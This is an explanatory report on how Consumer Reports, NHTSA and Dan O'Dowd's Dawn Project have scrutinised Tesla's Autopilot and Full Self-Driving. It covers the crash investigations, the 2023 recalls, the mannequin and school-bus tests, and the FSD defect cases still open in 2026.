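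Consumer Reports compared 12 driver-assistance systems in 40 tests each, on its track in Connecticut and on a 50-mile loop of public roads. Tesla came seventh in the ranking, published in January 2023, down from second in 2020. According to Electrek (2023), Consumer Reports scored the systems in five categories: capability and performance, keeping the driver engaged, ease of use, whether the system makes clear when it is safe to use, and how it handles an unresponsive driver. The testers did not evaluate automatic lane changes or responses to traffic lights, so Tesla got no credit for two of its more advanced features.

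Fisher said Autopilot ranked seventh because other systems had improved while Tesla had changed its basic functions little. A later version of the Consumer Reports ranking, with 17 systems, still placed Tesla around the middle. Fisher said this was because the car did not let the driver steer along with the system and did not monitor the driver effectively.

### What NHTSA relied on

NHTSA opened a new investigation into about 765,000 Teslas on August 13, 2021, less than 14 months after telling the NTSB that it saw no need for one. In its documents, the agency attributed the decision to 11 crashes rather than to the empty-seat test. In those crashes, Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles or other vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier crash. NHTSA had also sent Tesla a request for information on April 19, three days before Consumer Reports published its test.

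In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 collisions with emergency and road maintenance vehicles, after investigators added six to the original list and removed one. Where video existed, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed data from 11 of the crashes showed that every driver had their hands on the wheel and that none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. In nine of the 11, Autopilot gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and in four of those nine it gave none during its final period of use.

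This is better evidence than the chain on the steering wheel, because these drivers had satisfied Tesla's monitoring system and still failed to react to a hazard in plain view. The tampering objection doesn't apply here, since the monitoring could fail even with drivers who followed its rules.

Investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, mostly because they lacked data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the remaining 467 fall into three groups:

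| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have responded to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of them, it would have been visible for at least five seconds, according to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 2017 the agency had thought that most Autopilot crashes happened fast and left little time to react, and that Brown's long distraction was unusual, but with more crashes to examine, it found many that resembled his.

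NHTSA also tested cars itself and sent requests for information to 12 other manufacturers. Its findings did not name Consumer Reports, but they did say that staff had reviewed "related publications" on partial automation, which could include the group's work. The agency's case was also much broader, because Consumer Reports had focused on attention, whereas more than half of the 467 crashes involved slippery roads or accidental disengagement.

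Even so, NHTSA came to agree with several of the group's criticisms:

| Criticism | Consumer Reports | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Autopilot" encourages too much trust | July 2016 | April 2024 |
| Tesla appears to be an outlier in the industry | May 2019 | April 2024 |
| Hands on the wheel do not prove attention | April 2021 | June 2022 |

NHTSA also used the word "outlier", meaning that Tesla had combined weak monitoring with a system that drivers could easily engage and use widely. The agency found, much as Fisher had complained, that Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver persisted. These findings show that Consumer Reports had identified real weaknesses, in some cases years before NHTSA did, though the agency may have reached its conclusions independently, since both were examining the same cars.

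### The recall and the dispute over the fix

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and on December 12 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. The company describes the recall as voluntary. The software update enlarged some warnings, made monitoring stricter in certain situations and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored alerts. It also added an optional setting meant to make it clearer when Autosteer had switched off.

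Consumer Reports tried the update almost immediately. Funkhouser told Fortune (2023) that she could still use Autopilot on roads other than controlled-access highways, and that she couldn't test the other changes because Tesla had described them too vaguely. After more testing in early 2024, the group found that the system was still too easy to misuse, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says*.

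Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, supported part of this criticism. *Tesla rated 'poor' in automated driving safety test* (Krisher, 2024) reported that the institute rated Tesla "poor" in March, but rated only one of the 14 systems it tested "acceptable". Tesla may have been unusual in how much it let drivers do, but inadequate safeguards were common across the industry.

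On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to check whether the fix had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury, but this count alone is weak evidence because some crashes would happen even with a good fix. The agency's own tests gave stronger evidence. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Consumer Reports had also tried Autopilot with a covered camera in 2021, but to see whether the system would work at all.

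NHTSA also objected that owners of recalled cars had to turn on the new Autosteer setting themselves and could turn it off, even while driving. It asked why Tesla had not included other relevant changes in the recall, such as one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

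The agency asked Tesla for the number of miles driven on Autopilot with and without the fix, which would let it compare crash rates. But Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire first response, in July 2024, and NHTSA released no public version. The public can see only how many cars received the update, not how it affected drivers. By the end of 2025 the total was 2,007,492, or almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

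NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query. If it was still open in early December 2026, it had lasted more than two and a half years, against a target of eight months. The agency could still press Tesla for a stronger fix or accept the existing one.

### Attention and FSD

The recall query excludes FSD, so its outcome will not show how well Tesla monitors drivers who use the newer system. The issue became more pressing in December 2025, when Musk said FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel is illegal in most states and keeps drivers from supervising the car.

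In 2026 the Model Y passed NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests, which cover automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, and blind-spot warning and intervention. These features can prevent crashes whether or not a car has FSD. But the tests measure how the car responds to a hazard, not whether the driver is paying attention, so passing them is not a rating of FSD and does not resolve the complaint that Consumer Reports has made since 2016.

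## Advertising for a ban: Dan O'Dowd and the Dawn Project

In January 2022 Dan O'Dowd bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* to campaign for a ban on FSD Beta, the test version of FSD that some owners were already using. NHTSA can ignore an advertisement, so O'Dowd needed to persuade voters, lawmakers or Tesla's customers to press the agency.

He also ran for the US Senate in California that year with FSD as his only issue. Electrek (2022) reported that he spent several million dollars on political commercials against the software. He won 1.1 percent of the vote in the Democratic primary, according to Stumpf's *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (2022).

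### The demand and O'Dowd's business interest

The Dawn Project wants FSD switched off until Tesla fixes its defects. O'Dowd has sometimes asked for more, as when he launched a national television campaign in August 2022 and called on NHTSA to ban FSD until Elon Musk "proves it won't mow down children" (Fortune, 2022). Ralph Nader made a similar appeal to NHTSA that month.

The difference matters legally. NHTSA can already seek a recall over a particular defect, so switching FSD off until Tesla repairs one is at least close to its existing powers. A ban until Tesla proves the software safe would reverse the burden of proof, which now falls on NHTSA. O'Dowd seemed to recognize this in his commercial when he said "we need regulations" to keep such cars off the road, according to *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests*.

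O'Dowd's company, Green Hills Software, makes operating systems and programming tools for aircraft and cars. He has said that automotive software is about 40 percent of its business, and it has supplied carmakers including BMW. Carscoops noted that critics could therefore see Green Hills as a competitor of Tesla. The conflict of interest is real but fairly indirect, since drivers can't buy Green Hills products in place of FSD. But the company could gain if Tesla lost market share to the carmakers it supplies, or if regulators demanded the "unhackable" software that the Dawn Project promotes. That is a good reason to check the group's tests carefully.

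### The mannequin video

The Dawn Project released its best-known video on August 9, 2022. The video showed a test the group had run on June 21 at the Willow Springs track in Rosamond, California, in which a 2019 Model 3 hit a stationary, child-sized mannequin three times.

The next day, Electrek reported that the testers had never engaged FSD. Stumpf explained that viewers were suspicious because, in the edited footage, the screen showed no Autopilot icon, the line marking the car's planned path stayed gray, and the speed did not match the group's published instructions. Musk shared the Electrek article and called the test a "scam video".

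The group responded by releasing raw footage from inside the car, in which the screen appeared to show FSD running. Art Haynie, who drove the car, signed an affidavit that the system was on. John (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Raw footage shows Tesla FSD Beta was active*, written for Drive Tesla, a website for Tesla enthusiasts. The evidence therefore favors the Dawn Project's claim that FSD was engaged, although the group had invited the dispute by editing its first video badly.

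O'Dowd's claim that the cars would "indiscriminately mow down children" is harder to defend. After the video appeared, Tesla owners ran their own tests with mannequins, and some cars avoided the mannequins while others hit them. The test in the video showed that FSD could fail to stop for a child-sized object, but the owners' results suggest that it did not always fail.

In a cease-and-desist letter to O'Dowd dated August 11, Tesla (2022) called the advertisements defamatory, said they showed "unsafe and improper use" of its features, and demanded that he stop distributing them. Tesla relied partly on Electrek's article, even though Drive Tesla had reported on the raw footage a day earlier. O'Dowd refused and used the letter for more publicity, calling Musk a "crybaby".

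Tesla's complaint about improper use has some merit, because FSD requires a driver who is ready to brake, and Haynie let the car hit the mannequin. The video therefore shows what the software does when the driver fails to intervene, but not how often a real driver would fail. Still, NHTSA has to consider foreseeable inattention when it looks for defects, so the software's behavior without a driver's help is relevant.

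### What NHTSA told the public

On August 17, 2022, NHTSA warned that consumers "should never attempt to create their own test scenarios" for vehicle technology and that doing so could be highly dangerous. A video of a Tesla owner using a child to test FSD prompted the warning, according to Bloomberg's *Don't Use Your Kids to Test Tesla's Safety Features, NHTSA Warns* (2022).

NHTSA was mainly worried about tests with real people, whereas the Dawn Project had used a mannequin on a closed track. But the agency's advice also covered amateur tests more generally, which it contrasted with its own controlled procedures. The advice was not a ruling on the group's video or its demand for a ban.

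The agency also disclosed that it owned a 2017 Model S that had received FSD Beta on April 1, more than two months before the Willow Springs test. The car was at its facility in East Liberty, Ohio. NHTSA could therefore look for problems with FSD without relying on anything O'Dowd sent it.

The Dawn Project has since sent videos of its tests to NHTSA. An NHTSA spokesperson said the agency had an open investigation into FSD, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. This appears to be the closest NHTSA has come to a direct reply, and it neither accepts nor rejects the group's evidence.

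### Did the 2023 advertisement produce a recall?

The Dawn Project spent about $600,000 on a regional commercial during the Super Bowl on February 12, 2023. Four days later, news broke that Tesla was recalling 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. O'Dowd told Hetzner (2023), in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech*, that the campaign had "achieved our goal".

The dates in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) rule out the commercial as the cause:

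| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 25 | NHTSA asks Tesla to file a recall |
| February 7 | Tesla agrees |
| February 12 | The Dawn Project's commercial airs |
| February 15 | Tesla submits its recall report |
| February 16 | The recall becomes public |

The content of the recall gives little support to the argument that O'Dowd's earlier work influenced NHTSA, though he had been campaigning for a year by then. The recall covered four situations: crossing some intersections on a yellow light that was about to change, stopping too briefly at stop signs, adjusting speed in variable speed zones, and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. None of them involved failing to detect a child. Krisher reported that NHTSA's own testing had found an unreasonable risk because FSD did not follow traffic laws closely enough.

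The remedy was also much weaker than a ban. Tesla promised a free software update in the coming weeks to improve how the cars handled those four situations, and its report contained no plan to switch FSD off in the meantime. Fortune (2023) reported that Raj Rajkumar, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor, questioned whether NHTSA would require tests of the update before Tesla sent it out.

O'Dowd had some basis for his narrower claim to Hetzner that the recall showed Tesla acknowledging flaws. Tesla filed a formal defect report estimating that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect. But it also said there that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "out of an abundance of caution". It had identified 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths. The much larger Autopilot recall that December also left the software running.

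### The 2024 advertisements and the NTSB seal

O'Dowd returned to the Super Bowl in February 2024 with two commercials, which cost $552,000 according to CarAdvice's *‘Boycott Tesla’*. This time the group also asked viewers to boycott Tesla, which required no action from NHTSA. Musk welcomed the publicity, replying that the commercial would "greatly increase public awareness that a Tesla can drive itself", with supervision for now.

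In the second commercial, the Dawn Project accused Tesla of avoiding liability for Autopilot crashes by warning in the owner's manual that drivers should use the system only on highways. The commercial showed the NTSB's official seal over crash footage, Electrek (2024) reported. The NTSB wrote to the group that using the seal this way was unlawful. In a public statement, NTSB (2024) said it had no involvement in the commercial, had not authorized the use of its seal and did not endorse the group's work.

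The Dawn Project removed the seal from its online video the next night, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Denies Involvement with The Dawn Project's Super Bowl Ad*. Using the seal was an unnecessary mistake, though the dispute did not show that the commercial was wrong about Tesla. The NTSB had already criticized Autopilot's safeguards and pressed NHTSA to act, and the group could have quoted those public findings instead. Its use of the seal led the federal body most sympathetic to its concerns to distance itself from the campaign.

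### The Austin school-bus test

School buses had featured in the 2024 campaign, as School Transportation News reported. In June 2025, shortly before Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, O'Dowd staged a live demonstration there with a school bus that had its stop arm out and its red lights flashing. He used a Model Y with FSD version 13.2.9, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test*. The Dawn Project says the demonstration recreated a 2023 crash in North Carolina that critically injured a child.

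On each of eight runs, the car passed the bus illegally and struck a child mannequin. According to The Dawn Project (2026), FSD never braked, disengaged or alerted the driver. If the runs were independent and each had the same chance of failure, below about 69 percent, eight failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So the result is good evidence of a repeatable fault in that setup. It cannot give a failure rate around school buses in general, because the testers repeated one scenario with one software version.

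Passing the bus is more informative than hitting the mannequin. Testers can choose when a mannequin enters the road, and if it appears late enough, no driver could stop. A stationary bus with flashing lights gives much more warning, and a car that stops for it never reaches the mannequin. NHTSA could also easily repeat this part of the test.

A supervising driver could have stopped the car, so the test does not show how dangerous FSD is with an attentive person at the wheel. That objection no longer applies once Tesla removes the driver. If Tesla's robotaxis use software with the same fault, a demonstration that FSD passes school buses is therefore more relevant to them than to the privately owned cars that O'Dowd wanted NHTSA to deal with first.

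### The 2026 report to Congress and NHTSA

On April 30, 2026, the Dawn Project delivered a report to NHTSA and members of Congress. It combined the group's road tests with public crash data and incidents involving Tesla's robotaxis. The Dawn Project made three requests to NHTSA, Congress and the California legislature:

- Close the "Level 2 loophole".
- Require companies to register each system's operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which it can operate safely.
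- Require real-time crash reporting, with immediate access for regulators, police and the public.

These requests are more modest than a ban and closer to what the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Reports want. The Dawn Project overstated the first problem when it said that Level 2 status exempts Tesla from most reporting requirements for automated vehicles. NHTSA's crash-reporting order also covers Level 2 cars, though with narrower criteria. Registration might achieve less than the group hopes, because Tesla already says FSD works on any type of road and could register a very broad domain unless the rules also required evidence that the system was safe there.

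The group cites 3,069 crashes and 59 deaths since 2021, figures it attributes to NHTSA data. In a press release about FSD, O'Dowd described the dead as people killed in crashes "involving Tesla's self-driving software". But the figures also cover Autopilot, which was standard equipment for years and may well account for a large share of them. Like other crash counts, they do not show that the software caused the crashes.

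Outsiders cannot simply subtract the Autopilot crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in the public records left it unclear which of the two systems was running. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described the same problem in a crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a Pennsylvania school board member. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. Faster crash reports would not fix this unless NHTSA also required companies to disclose which system was on.

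The Dawn Project also said, based on incident data from Tesla, that robotaxis in Austin had crashed at about four times the rate of the average human driver, even with trained safety monitors aboard. The comparison is fair only if it counts the same kinds of crash for robotaxis and human drivers, which is difficult because people often do not report minor collisions.

### NHTSA's two FSD investigations

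By the time the Dawn Project delivered its report, NHTSA was already running two defect investigations into FSD:

| | Reduced visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 17, 2024 | October 7, 2025 |
| Prompted by | Crash reports | Owners' complaints, crash reports and media reports |
| Stage | Engineering analysis since March 2026 | Preliminary evaluation |
| Estimated number of cars | 3,203,754 | 2,882,566 |
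| Latest public step found | Information request, July 2, 2026 | Information request, December 3, 2025 |

The visibility investigation began with four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla has software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them. By March 2026 investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

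Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thought that limitations in Tesla's data could have led the company to report too few crashes. This is a stronger argument for better crash reporting than the Dawn Project's totals, because NHTSA based it on what Tesla had told investigators.

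The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for its mileage in each driving mode and for material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had started removing radar from its cars in 2021. The case still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

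The traffic-violation investigation is closer to the Dawn Project's complaints, since it mainly concerns cars that run red lights or enter opposing lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) focuses on whether FSD acts too unexpectedly for the driver to intervene. O'Dowd's tests do not measure this, because his drivers deliberately let the car continue.

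When NHTSA opened the case, it cited three press articles, from *MotorTrend*, *Business Insider* and *Forbes*, about FSD in use on public roads. Its opening summary did not mention the Dawn Project. NHTSA may have seen the group's videos, but nothing in the public file indicates that they prompted the investigation. The file also does not list school buses among the main problems, although it allows investigators to consider other traffic violations.

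Senator Richard Blumenthal and other lawmakers are more likely to have influenced the case. In September 2025 they urged NHTSA to investigate FSD at railroad crossings, citing a rise in near-collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation a month later, the two main kinds of incident in its summary did not involve trains, but the agency included railroad crossings in the scope. By December it had added them to its description of the alleged defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

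The Dawn Project briefed policymakers throughout 2025 and has alleged that FSD drives onto active train tracks, so it could have encouraged the senators' interest. But Xinhua's account of the senators' request does not mention the group, and there is no clear public evidence that they relied on its work. NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the case by early December 2026, about six months past its eight-month target.
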